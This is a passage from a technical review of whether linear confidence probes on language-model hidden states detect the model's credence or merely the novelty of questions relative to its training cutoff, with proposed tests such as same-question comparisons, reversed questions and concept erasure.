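Kazei's probes used the hidden state at a single token. Sarfati and colleagues instead combined the hidden states of all tokens up to a chosen point, including the tokens of the question and the articles. For tokens with hidden states h₁ to h_N, they tried three ways of doing this:

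| Method | What the probe receives |
|---|---|
| Mean pooling | (1/N) Σ hᵢ |
| Attention pooling | Σ aᵢhᵢ, where aᵢ is proportional to exp(q·hᵢ) and the aᵢ sum to 1 |
| Covariance pooling | (1/N) Σ (Lᵀhᵢ)(Rᵀhᵢ)ᵀ |

Attention pooling learns a vector q that gives some tokens more weight than others. Covariance pooling learns two matrices, L and R, which each reduce a hidden state to 64 numbers. It then multiplies every number from the first set by every number from the second and averages each product across tokens. The result shows which features of the hidden state tend to occur together, which a simple average can't.

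In each case, a linear probe turns the pooled numbers into a probability with the σ function. The probe is trained to predict whether the forecast proves right. Another language model labels each forecast right or wrong by comparing it with the known outcome, so that "FBI" matches "Federal Bureau of Investigation".

The researchers trained probes on all 36 layers and at seven points from the start to the end of the model's reasoning. They chose a covariance probe on layer 21 that covers the prompt and the written reasoning. Attention probes ranked forecasts about as well but were persistently overconfident.

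Pooling gives the probe easy access to the question's wording, including any years and names, so a text-only baseline is even more important here than for a probe on one late token.

### Better calibration but no better ranking

The table compares the probe with the model's stated confidence for EF-8B and for two models the researchers did not train to forecast, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air.

| Model and questions | ECE, probe | ECE, stated | AUROC, probe | AUROC, stated |
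|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B, main test set | 0.044 | 0.093 | 0.756 | 0.758 |
| EF-8B, Sky Sports | 0.064 | 0.089 | – | – |
| EF-8B, Al Jazeera | 0.140 | 0.178 | – | 0.587 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.054 | 0.287 | 0.768 | 0.669 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.102 | 0.255 | 0.783 | 0.691 |

On the main test set, the probe halved EF-8B's calibration error but ranked its forecasts no better than the stated confidence did. The stated confidence was fairly accurate below 0.5 and too high above it. Forecasts with a stated confidence of about 0.93 were right 70% of the time, and those at about 0.75 only 44%.

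A simple conversion table could correct such errors without using the hidden states. It would replace 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44, which keeps the forecasts in the same order and leaves AUROC unchanged. The probe was fitted to the outcomes of thousands of forecasts, while the stated confidence received no such adjustment. The probe's lower ECE is useful in practice, but it is weak evidence that the probe found a confidence in the hidden states that the model did not express.

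In a separate experiment on mathematics, Sarfati and colleagues included an adjusted version of the models' stated confidence. For one of the two models, it had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than the probe (0.125 against 0.143).

The Sky Sports and Al Jazeera questions test whether the results hold for other news sources and later dates. The Al Jazeera questions come from late 2025 and the first three months of 2026. The probe remained better calibrated than the stated confidence on both sources, but its ECE on Al Jazeera was about three times as high as on the main test set.

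This increase in ECE doesn't settle whether novelty affects the probe. ECE would rise if the probe lowered its scores too much for later events, making it underconfident, or if it didn't lower them even though those events were harder to predict, making it overconfident. The Sky Sports questions and the 2026 Al Jazeera questions also come without news articles, so their prompts are less than a quarter as long as those in the main test set. This change in format could have shifted the scores as much as the change in date.

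The probe's AUROC on these questions would be more informative, because a uniform shift in the scores wouldn't affect it. For Al Jazeera, the paper reports only the AUROC of the stated confidence, and that AUROC fell close to chance. If the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.75 there, the probe would contain information that the stated confidence lacks.

### The GLM models

The GLM results show that a model doesn't need special training in forecasting for such a probe to work. Sarfati and colleagues trained these probes on 11,835 forecasts, three for each of 3,945 questions, and left the models unchanged. On both models, the probe had a higher AUROC than the model's stated confidence.

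Part of that advantage may have come from the models drafting their answers while reasoning. GLM-4.7-Flash often wrote its answer in its reasoning before giving it formally, and GLM-4.5-Air sometimes wrote its probability there. After the researchers removed these cases, the probe's AUROC exceeded that of the stated confidence by 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash (confidence interval −0.006 to 0.111, which includes zero) and by 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (0.069 to 0.149).

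The test questions may not be post-cutoff for GLM-4.7-Flash. Its developer, Zhipu, released it on 20 January 2026 (gmt8press, *The Zhipu GLM-4.7-Flash is officially launched and open-sourced*, 2026), five months after the last test answers became known. Enterprise DNA, which keeps a catalogue of AI models, listed the model's knowledge cutoff as "not established" in November 2026. If the training data covers some of the test period, the model could recall some answers, and the probe could score better by detecting which ones. The EF-8B result doesn't have this problem.

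The three probes have similar AUROCs, from 0.756 to 0.783, although the stated confidences range from 0.669 to 0.758. The GLM prompts contained more relevant articles than EF-8B's, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. The probes' AUROCs could be similar because the probes mostly detect what makes a question easy or hard for any model, or because all three models have similar credences. Training a probe on one model's hidden states to predict another model's success, as Ashuach and colleagues did, would help distinguish these explanations.

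### Ranking questions before the model reasons

Probes applied only to the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning, already reached an AUROC of about 0.76. The test set contains ten forecasts per question, all from the same prompt, so such a probe gives all ten the same score. It can rank questions by how likely the model is to answer them correctly, but it can't separate right forecasts from wrong ones on the same question.

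The AUROC of 0.756 at the end of the reasoning is hardly more informative about this. With ten forecasts on each of 302 questions, there are about 2.1 million pairs of one right and one wrong forecast. Each question has at most 25 such pairs among its own forecasts (five right times five wrong), so at most 7,550 pairs, under 0.4% of the total, compare forecasts on the same question. A probe could therefore reach 0.756 without separating right from wrong forecasts on any one question.

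This fits a broad version of the novelty reading, in which the probe detects how familiar or well documented a question is. Using another language model as judge, Sarfati and colleagues found that EF-8B was right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the right answer and 26% to 33% of the time when they didn't.

A rough calculation shows how far this alone could take a probe. If 10% of prompts contain the answer, and accuracy is 90% with it and 30% without it, overall accuracy is 36%, close to the actual 37%. Of the right forecasts, 25% then come from prompts with the answer, compared with about 2% of the wrong ones. A score that detected only whether the answer was present would have an AUROC of

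½ + ½ × (0.25 − 0.02) ≈ 0.62

That explains part of the 0.76, but other differences between questions account for much of the rest. Some questions have few plausible answers. One asks where the second leg of a 2025 Champions League play-off between Rangers and Club Brugge will be played. Its background note explains that each team hosts one match, so only two stadiums are likely, and a model that knows European football can name both. *OpenForecaster*, the summary by Chandak and colleagues, mentions a question about who will be named chief executive of Procter & Gamble by 31 July 2025. The company is just as familiar, but knowing it well doesn't reveal who will be chosen.

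The high AUROC before reasoning is also compatible with the probe reading credence, because the model seems to form most of its forecast by then. Sarfati and colleagues tested this on a larger model, EF-32B, by inserting an empty reasoning section so that it had to answer at once. For 67% of the test questions, the immediate answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning. Stated confidence barely changed on average, and the rank correlation between confidence with and without reasoning was 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

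They also measured how widely EF-32B spread its probability across answers before reasoning. They took its eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities to add up to 1, and calculated the entropy H with natural logarithms. H is 0 if one answer has all the probability and about 2.1 if all eight are equally likely. After reasoning, the model was right on 56% of the third of questions with the lowest H, 39% of the middle third and 13% of the highest third. Using only these three groups to predict whether the model was right gives an AUROC of 0.71, close to the probe's on EF-8B.

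H comes directly from the probabilities of possible answers, so it is closer to a measure of credence than a trained probe's output is. The result shows that the model's probabilities differ between equally new questions in a way that predicts success, but it doesn't show that the probe on EF-8B uses those probabilities. H may also depend on familiarity and on the articles, which contained the right answer for 16% of the questions with the lowest H and 5% of those with the highest.

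Even if credence exists before the reasoning, a probe might detect it more easily afterwards. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in most layers, probes on hidden states after a solution had lower calibration error than probes on hidden states before it. In the forecasting study, ranking also improved with the depth of reasoning, but the published AUROCs suggest the improvement was small.

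### Missing baselines

Sarfati and colleagues report no text-only or familiarity baseline. In the GLM experiments, they trained probes on shuffled labels, and those probes scored near chance. They also checked that the length of the written reasoning didn't explain the result for GLM-4.5-Air.

Shuffling the labels shows that a probe can't score high just because it has many weights or the test procedure is faulty. It doesn't rule out that the probe detects only novelty, because shuffling breaks the link between correctness and every property of the question. A probe that detected only unfamiliar names would also fall to chance, since those names would no longer predict wrong answers.

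A suitable text-only baseline for this study would receive the whole prompt, including the articles. It could learn that questions about locations are easier than questions about people, or that forecasts are usually worse when the prompt states, as some do, that no relevant articles were found. When Chandak and colleagues earlier trained Qwen3-8B on unfiltered questions, its forecasting got worse, which they think happened because it learned shortcuts from the text. The published version of their paper, *Curating the Future*, repeats this explanation.

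A familiarity baseline could use page views for the people and places in the question, as Cheang and colleagues did for old facts. It might do well on OpenForesight, where nearly 45% of the answers in the training data are people's names and another 20% are locations.

### Removing and inserting articles

The best evidence against the view that confidence probes read only novelty comes from an experiment that kept each question the same and changed the articles. Sarfati and colleagues designed it to test whether the model's written reasoning reveals what influenced its forecast.

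In the first part, they removed articles one at a time from 354 questions that had at least one, which gave 1,303 comparisons. EF-8B made three forecasts for each version of a prompt, and they averaged the stated probabilities. They also reran the original prompts so that both sides of each comparison came from the same procedure.

The second part added one misleading article, written by Claude Sonnet 4, to each of 489 questions. EF-8B adopted the false evidence and cited it on 81% of the questions, and mentioned but resisted it on 15%. It adopted the evidence without mentioning it on only 12 questions.

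For each of these 1,792 changes, the researchers compared the change in stated probability with the change in the score of a probe, this time an attention probe on layer 20. The two moved in the same direction in 84% of cases. Their rank correlation was 0.64 for the signed changes and 0.57 for the size of the changes alone.

The date of the event and the people in the question stayed the same throughout, so a probe that responded only to these would have given the same score before and after each change. In the linear model of the two causal paths, the novelty term cancels out, leaving

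Δs = αΔc

If the stated probability is a fair guide to credence, the result suggests that the probe responds to credence (α is above zero). It doesn't measure β, the direct response to novelty, so the probe could still score every new question too low. The low ECE on the main test set doesn't rule out such a response either, because if nearly all the training questions seemed new to the model, the constant b would have absorbed any uniform effect of novelty. The probe could then fail on a mixture of old and new questions, and Sarfati and colleagues did not test it on one.

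### What the probe may be picking up

The experiment doesn't establish that the probe detects credence, because the probe is also applied to the written reasoning. After losing a useful article, a model may write that the evidence is thin and then state a lower probability. The score from a probe that only detects cautious language would move in the same direction as the forecast. The reasoning may also contain a draft of the probability. The researchers removed such drafts in a check on GLM-4.5-Air but describe no such check for this experiment.

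Random variation could add to the agreement. The model reasons differently each time, so an average over only three forecasts per prompt varies by chance. If the probe ran on the same three forecasts, an unusually confident piece of reasoning would raise both the probe's score and the average probability, whether or not the article mattered. This would still count against a pure novelty reading, since the question is the same, but it would reflect the text of the reasoning more than the model's response to evidence.

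Sarfati and colleagues address part of this problem by examining cases where the forecast changed but the reasoning apparently didn't. In 107 of the 460 removals that moved the stated probability by more than 0.05, the reasoning differed from the original no more than repeated runs of the same prompt differed from each other. The probe's score still moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of these cases, by an average of 0.065. The average was 0.088 in cases where the forecast changed by a similar amount but the reasoning visibly changed too.

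The agreement in these 107 cases suggests that the probe isn't relying only on large changes in the text. But the researchers measured change by the overlap in words and character sequences. If the model replaced "likely" with "unlikely", or 70% with 50%, in several hundred words of reasoning, the overlap would hardly fall, even though the meaning would change greatly.

The articles could also make the probe and the forecast agree. The probe's input includes the prompt, so removing a relevant article changes that input. The probe could detect how much relevant material the prompt contains and give a lower score when there is less. The forecast would often become less confident for the same reason. Such a score would be close to a familiarity signal, except that the familiar material is in the prompt instead of the training data.

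The 84% figure also needs to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. If most removals lower both numbers, the numbers will often move in the same direction by chance. For example, two unrelated measures that each fall in 80% of cases would do so 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The correlation of 0.64 is harder to explain this way, although combining removals and insertions could raise it if removals tend to lower both numbers and insertions tend to raise both.

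Separate results for the misleading articles would be especially useful, because such an article can make the model more confident in a wrong answer. In those cases, a probe for credence should give a higher score and a perfect predictor of correctness a lower one. A probe that counted relevant articles would also give a higher score, so the test would separate credence from correctness but not from the amount of evidence. The published 84% combines insertions with removals, so it doesn't show which way the scores moved in these cases.

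The experiment would be cleaner with the probes that cover only the prompt, because the model has not yet written any reasoning at that point, so a change in the score could come only from how it processed the question and the articles. To check that the score depends on more than the amount of relevant material, researchers could compare two articles of similar length about the same event, one that makes the model's answer more likely and one that makes it less likely.

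### Mathematics problems

Sarfati and colleagues also trained separate probes on mathematics problems, whose answers don't depend on the date. They used Qwen3-8B and a version they had trained to give correct answers and well-calibrated confidence. The probes read the hidden state just before the final answer. The team trained them on 3,999 problems from a standard dataset and tested them on 145 problems from two American competitions, the AMC and the harder AIME, with four attempts at each problem.

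The probe had an AUROC of 0.89 on the original model, compared with 0.75 for the best alternative, which used the probability that the model assigned to its own words. On the specially trained version, the probe reached 0.93 and the alternative 0.87. Probes trained on random labels or on shuffled hidden states scored near chance.

These results show that a probe can predict correctness without using the date of an event, but not that the forecasting probe does so. The forecasting probe is a different probe on a different model, and a probe can't learn about cutoffs from mathematics problems.

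Differences in difficulty may explain part of the mathematics result, much as differences between questions affect the forecasting result. If the model solved 70% of the AMC problems and 20% of the AIME ones, a score that detected only which competition a problem came from would have an AUROC of 0.74. The probes did much better than that, but they had access to a complete attempt at each problem, which can contain a visible mistake or an unfinished step. A forecast, by contrast, can turn out wrong even when the reasoning behind it contains no error.

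## Tests that change novelty or credence while holding the other fixed

When Sarfati and colleagues removed or inserted news articles, the model's credence could change while the date of the event stayed the same. Several other designs change either novelty or credence while holding the other fixed, some more cleanly. They are useful only where a novelty probe and a credence probe would give different scores. Here, a novelty probe's score depends only on how new a question is to the model, and a credence probe's score equals the probability the model gives to its answer. A real probe's score may depend on both novelty and credence.

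### Several answers to one question

If a model answers the same question several times, the date and subject stay the same. A novelty probe gives all the answers the same score, so its AUROC within the question is 0.5. A credence probe gives a higher score to the answer the model finds more likely, which is usually right if the model is well informed. The probe has to read hidden states produced after the model starts to answer.

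Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran this test on logic puzzles. The model has 2.6 billion parameters and is "looped", meaning it runs its 48 layers four times on every token. Each puzzle lists some facts and rules and asks whether a statement is true, false or unknown. Kirin sampled four answers per puzzle and trained a linear probe on the hidden states of the prompt and the first 48 tokens of reasoning, leaving out answers that had stated a conclusion by then.

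Across puzzles, the probe had an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens. Much of this advantage came from puzzle difficulty. On a second set of 1,164 puzzles, Kirin added six facts about each puzzle to the baseline, such as the length of the prompt and the number of steps in the proof. The baseline then reached 0.681, the hidden states alone 0.683, and the two together 0.734. Adding the hidden states to the baseline gained 0.053, with a confidence interval of −0.006 to 0.109, which includes zero.

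Within puzzles, the probe scored the right answer above the wrong one in 74% of 73 test pairs (interval 64% to 83%), and the baseline did so in 52%. Difficulty can't explain this, because both answers in a pair are to the same puzzle. But the probe may have been detecting how early an answer reached its conclusion. In 78% of all 237 pairs, the wrong answer reached its conclusion first. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly and only 52% of the others. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt and the same 48 tokens did as well as the probe (75%), so the hidden states may have added no information beyond the visible text. On school mathematics and on a second version of the model, the probe's results within questions (53% and 57%) were consistent with chance.

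The puzzles have no dates, so Kirin's results are not direct evidence about forecasts. But Sarfati and colleagues have already collected several forecasts from EF-8B on each question, and a similar test could use those.

The answers to a forecasting question can themselves differ in familiarity. If one forecast names a famous politician and another names an obscure one, a probe that reads familiarity could score the famous name higher. Researchers could restrict the test to pairs of equally well-known names. They could also sample a hundred answers from the model and check whether the probe's scores follow how often the model gives each one. That frequency is a closer measure of the model's credence than whether the answer is correct.

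### Opposite outcomes

Suppose a model gives a 20% probability to Ukraine's parliament confirming Svyrydenko by 17 July 2025. Asked whether parliament will confirm her, it answers "no". Asked whether parliament will not confirm her, it answers "yes", which is the same prediction. What a probe should do when the question changes depends on its training target:

| Change | Probe for the event in the question | Probe for whether the answer is right | Novelty probe |
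|---|---|---|---|
| "Will" becomes "will not", and the model answers again | 0.2 → 0.8 | 0.8 → 0.8 | No change |
| The question stays the same, but the researcher replaces the answer "no" with "yes" | 0.2 → 0.2 | 0.8 → 0.2 | No change |

Reversing the question is therefore a good test of a probe for the event's probability. It doesn't work for probes trained on correctness, as most confidence probes are, because their scores would stay the same whether they read credence or novelty. To test those probes, the researcher has to replace the answer instead.

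Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced a way to build such pairs. They wanted to find out what a model takes to be true without using any labels. For each question, they wrote one text that ended in "Yes" and one that ended in "No". They subtracted the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and did the same for "No", so that the word itself wouldn't separate the two. They then trained a linear probe to minimise

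(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)²

where p₊ and p₋ are the probe's scores for the "Yes" and "No" texts. The first part is zero if the scores add up to 1. The second part stops the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71% of the time, compared with 67% for the models' own answers and 84% for a probe trained with labels.

The second part makes this a bad way to train a probe for forecasts. Scores of 0.8 and 0.2 carry a penalty of 0.04, while 1 and 0 carry none, so training pushes the probe towards certainty. But the first part is a good test for a probe trained another way. A novelty probe that gives 0.2 to both answers would fail it, because its scores add up to 0.4 instead of 1.

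A probe can also pass without reading credence. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the training method of Burns and colleagues doesn't optimise for knowledge, and shows in experiments that it can find other features instead. Novelty could be one of them. For example, a probe could favour "no" on every post-cutoff question and "yes" on every pre-cutoff one. Its scores for the two answers would always add up to 1 but depend only on the date. It could still be fairly accurate, since most events that people ask about don't happen. Researchers therefore need to check that the scores for "yes" differ between equally new questions.

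Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, applied similar checks to the probabilities that models state, using questions from prediction markets and news reports. All the events fell after the models' cutoffs. They measured inconsistency by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives probability a to an event and b to its opposite, this is

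V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

V is 0 if a and b add up to 1. Paleka and colleagues counted a pair as a failure if V was at least 0.01, roughly the value for forecasts of 0.5 and 0.6. OpenAI's o1-mini failed on 58% of the market questions and 52% of the news questions. A novelty probe that gave 0.2 to both outcomes would have a V of 0.45.

With failure rates this high, even a probe that read the model's credences perfectly might fail many of the checks. A fair test would compare the probe's V with the V of the stated probabilities on the same questions. A low V isn't enough on its own because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, a forecaster that always gives 50% passes.

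Another of their checks suggests a sharper test. If one event implies another, the second must be at least as probable. For example, if parliament confirms a prime minister by 31 July, it has also done so by 31 December, so extending the deadline can't lower the probability. But the later date is further beyond the cutoff, so a novelty probe that responds to distance in time would lower its score for the answer "yes". The stated probabilities of o1-mini broke the implication rule on 27% of the market questions and 18% of the news questions, at most about half as often as they broke the rule about opposites.

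None of these checks requires knowing the outcome. Paleka and colleagues built 3,000 of them for questions that resolve in 2028. Researchers could run a confidence probe on those questions today, but nobody seems to have done so.

### Near-certain future events and uncertain old facts

Astronomers predict eclipses long in advance, so a model trained on text up to 2024 should be nearly certain that there will be a total solar eclipse on 2 August 2027. A credence probe would score that prediction close to 1, but a novelty probe that responds to dates would score it low.

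A high score would be hard to interpret, however, because the training data probably mentions that eclipse, and the probe might be responding to a familiar event. Better questions are about days that nobody has written about and have answers that follow from general knowledge. Such questions are easy to write about the weather, and past weather also provides old facts that a model can't be sure of.

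As an invented example, take four groups of 100 yes/no questions on the pattern below. The model's credence in its own answer is 0.95 for every certain question and 0.55 for every uncertain one. The last three columns give the average score from a credence probe, a novelty probe and a probe that mixes the two:

| Group | Example | Credence | Novelty | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past, certain | Did Paris stay below 40°C on 1 March 1985? | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
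| Past, uncertain | Did it rain in Paris on 1 March 1985? | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Future, certain | Will Paris stay below 40°C on 1 March 2031? | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Future, uncertain | Will it rain in Paris on 1 March 2031? | 0.55 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

The mixed probe reads credence correctly but subtracts 2 from the log-odds of every answer about the future. The gap between its outputs for certain and uncertain questions is 2.7 in log-odds for both past and future events. In probabilities, the gap is 0.40 for past events and 0.58 for future ones, which could wrongly suggest that certainty matters more for future events. Researchers should therefore compare the groups in log-odds, where the effects of date and certainty are additive.

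The example also shows why ordinary test sets are uninformative. Suppose the model gets 95 of every 100 certain questions right and 55 of every 100 uncertain ones. The AUROCs are then:

| Questions in the test | Credence probe | Novelty probe |
|---|---|---|
| Past certain and future uncertain | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Past uncertain and future certain | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| All four groups | 0.77 | 0.50 |

A benchmark of well-known old facts and open questions about the future resembles the top row, where the two probes do equally well. The middle row uses only 200 questions and reverses the novelty probe's ranking.

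*Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) comes closest to this test, although it measured the models' predictions and not a probe. It asked models about years after their training data ended and calculated how evenly they spread probability over a fixed set of answers. Uncertainty was highest for facts that change often and lowest for facts that shouldn't change, as expected if credence depends on the event as well as the date. But in a model trained with dates attached to its text, uncertainty about the stable facts also began to rise after 2022, a few years past the end of training. Distance in time therefore seems to lower a model's credence even where it shouldn't.

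If a confidence probe gave low scores to near-certain future events, researchers would need to check the model's probabilities for those events before concluding that the probe is wrong. A model that assigns only a 70% probability to Paris staying below 40°C in March 2031 is underconfident, and a good probe's score should reflect that 70%.

The certain and uncertain questions should each cover a mix of topics. If every certain question is about temperature and every uncertain one about rain, a probe could separate them by topic. Some of the certain questions should have the answer "no", and a text-only classifier should get the same training data as the probe. The probe and the classifier should both be trained on other questions, because a probe fitted to these four groups could learn which templates are easy.

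### The same question put to models with different cutoffs

Elbadry and colleagues put the same questions to models with different cutoffs, using facts that had changed between the cutoffs. Such facts would do little to show whether a confidence probe reads credence or novelty. The later model has probably read the answer, so its credence should be higher and the question is also less new to it.

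The design works better with questions that neither model can answer from memory. Whether it rained in Paris on 1 March 2021 is about as uncertain for a model trained up to 2020 as for one trained up to 2022, but the date is new only to the earlier model. A credence probe should give about the same score on both models, while a novelty probe should give a lower score on the earlier model.

Each model needs its own probe, because two models' hidden states aren't directly comparable. One probe may give higher scores in general, so the comparison needs a reference set of equally uncertain questions about dates before both cutoffs:

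D = [s_early(between) − s_early(before)] − [s_late(between) − s_late(before)]

Here s is a probe's average score in log-odds, "early" and "late" are the two models, and "between" and "before" are the two sets of dates. D is 0 for a credence probe if the models are equally unsure throughout, and negative for a novelty probe.

Suitable series of models exist, but most of the models are small or historical. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces language models trained on old Polish text, lists several. TiMaGPT has twelve models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, each the size of the smallest GPT-2. ChronoGPT has one model for every year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B has 4-billion-parameter models with cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

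Qian and colleagues used their financial facts to test TiMaGPT and ChronoGPT at five cutoffs each, along with one model from a third series. Accuracy was between 25% and 30%, close to the chance level of about 27%, both before and after every cutoff. Because the models did so poorly even on facts from before their cutoffs, they provide few examples of well-founded confidence for training a probe.

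Larger models with a strict cutoff do react to later events. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters only on text from 1700 to 1913. They gave it descriptions of 2,344 historical events up to 2025 and measured surprise in bits per byte of text, which is higher when the model assigns the text a lower probability. Surprise increased for events after 1913 but stayed comparatively flat for Llama 3.1 8B, a modern model.

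Strict cutoffs are hard to achieve, though. Luo and colleagues note that another model, whose training text was meant to end in 1930, could name the person who was US president in 1936. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) describes a first attempt at a classical Chinese model with an 1840 cutoff. The software dated each book by the first dynasty name it found in the opening lines, so it assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty.

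Liu also ran the best-controlled comparison of cutoffs, using small models with the same architecture and training procedure but different collections of books. The comparison measured the ratio of surprise at accounts of events after 1840 to surprise at accounts of events up to 1820, with both adjusted for a modern model's surprise at the same text. The ratio was 1.33 for the model whose books ended at 1840. Adding later court records to the training data lowered it to 1.16, and the two models began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records start.

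In a larger model from the same project, surprise rose gradually, from 0.88 times the modern model's for the 1770s to 1.04 times for the 1820s and 1.31 times for the 1850s. The court chronicles in its training data stop in 1820, and other sources thin out at different times. A novelty signal may therefore strengthen over decades instead of appearing all at once at the cutoff. Researchers who compare only "before" and "after" could miss part of it, especially with events close to the cutoff.

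These studies show that changing the training data changes what is new to a model, which the test requires. They measured surprise at a text, not the score of a confidence probe, and that part of the test remains to be done.

A cheaper substitute is to tell one model to behave as if it had an earlier cutoff. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* with 900 historical events and ten cutoffs for each, from the year of the event to nine years before it. With a simple instruction, Llama 3.3 70B correctly denied the event in 72% of cases. Its success rate rose to 90% when it first restated its cutoff and recalled relevant facts from before it. On questions about the indirect consequences of later events, asking GPT-4o to reason step by step lowered its success rate from 51% to 25%.

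If the probe's score doesn't change under such an instruction, the result is inconclusive, because the instruction may not have moved the tense boundary. A drop in the score would be more informative if the model's accuracy stayed the same, because the score of a probe for correctness should not have dropped in that case.

### Removing the date direction

Researchers can also try to remove information about the cutoff from the hidden states and then run the probe again. This is called concept erasure. *LEACE* (2023) gives a method with an exact guarantee. It proves that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess at telling two groups apart if, and only if, the groups have the same average hidden state. To make the averages equal with the smallest possible change, it replaces each hidden state h with

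r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − h̄)

where h̄ is the overall average. W rescales the hidden states so that they vary equally in every direction, P picks out the direction in which the averages of old and new questions differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. With only two groups, this removes a single direction.

A novelty probe that responds only to this direction would give every question the same score after the erasure, but a perfect credence probe's scores would change too. In the linear model of the two causal paths, the average score drops by αγ + β at the cutoff, where αγ comes through the model's credence and β is the probe's direct response to novelty. Erasure removes both parts. If novelty gives the model a good reason to be less sure, erasing it also removes a legitimate part of the credence. The probe's overall AUROC should therefore drop under both accounts.

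He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, worked out how large this side effect is. They study image data, but the algebra applies to any linear score. Let d be the gap between the average scores of right and wrong answers, and suppose it is the same for old and new questions. If old and new questions must have the same average score overall, then among wrong answers

average score (new) − average score (old) = (accuracy on old − accuracy on new) × d

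With Qwen3-1.7B's accuracies on Kazei's benchmark, wrong answers to new questions would score 0.28d higher after erasure than wrong answers to old ones. With Llama 3.2 3B's accuracies, they would score 0.80d higher, so a wrong answer about 2025 would score almost as high as a right answer about 1995.

He and colleagues also derive the effect on AUROC when scores are normally distributed with the same spread in every group. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.85 among old questions and among new ones, and erasure changes neither figure. For pairs of a correct answer to an old question and a wrong answer to a new one, the AUROC after erasure would be 0.77 for Qwen and 0.58 for Llama. In He and colleagues' own experiments, with four image models and 85 pairs of facial attributes, the predicted losses tracked the measured ones.

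Erasure can also remove too little. In chest X-rays, He and colleagues erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube, which is closely associated with a collapsed lung, but a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. Similarly, a probe might still distinguish old from new among the questions a model gets wrong. The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers, so a small neural network may recover what a linear probe can't.

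Erasing the difference between questions before and after the cutoff can also leave other kinds of novelty in place, such as the order of learning or familiarity with a name. Each would need its own labels and erasure. Even one erasure needs a lot of data, because the difference that remains on new questions grows with the ratio of the hidden state's dimension to the number of examples. Kazei's benchmark has fewer questions than the hidden state has dimensions, so the erasure might work on the questions used to fit it and fail on others. Compressing the hidden states first, as Kazei did, would largely avoid this.

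Erasing the date only from the hidden states that the probe receives shows whether the probe uses the date. To learn whether the model uses the date to form its credence, researchers have to erase it from the hidden states while the model is running. Later layers might then recover the date from the remaining information, which is why *LEACE* also includes a procedure that erases a concept from every layer in turn.

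Researchers could make the result easier to interpret by measuring AUROC among equally new questions, where differences in credence should survive the erasure. They could also use the alternative to ordinary erasure that He and colleagues propose, which here would remove the difference between old and new questions separately among right answers and among wrong ones. The probe could then still give new questions lower scores on average because the model gets more of them wrong, but it couldn't linearly penalize newness beyond that. In the X-ray data, this method recovered most of the accuracy lost to ordinary erasure. It controls for correctness rather than credence, so it would work best for a probe on a well-calibrated model.

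### The order in which to run the tests

The cheapest tests use answers and hidden states that researchers have already stored, and the most expensive ones require new models. A sensible order, with the result that would count against the probe at each step, is:

1. **Compare several answers to the same question.** If the researchers kept more than one answer per question, this needs no further runs of the model. An AUROC near 0.5 within questions, alongside a high overall AUROC, counts against a probe that reads the answer.
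2. **Replace the answer, reverse the question or extend the deadline.** This needs new prompts but no outcomes. It counts against a correctness probe if "yes" and "no" get the same low score, or if the score for "yes" falls when the deadline moves back and the model's own probability doesn't.
3. **Run the four groups of questions.** Someone has to write several hundred matched questions and check the model's probabilities for them. The probe fails if near-certain future events score below uncertain old facts although the model is more confident about the future events.
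4. **Erase the date direction.** This needs thousands of labelled questions, or compressed hidden states. A lower overall AUROC is not evidence against the probe. The worrying result is a fall to chance among equally new questions, since the probe must then have ranked them by something closely tied to the date direction.
5. **Compare models with different cutoffs.** This needs models that are alike except for their training dates, and a separate probe for each. A clearly negative D on questions about which the models are equally unsure counts against the probes.
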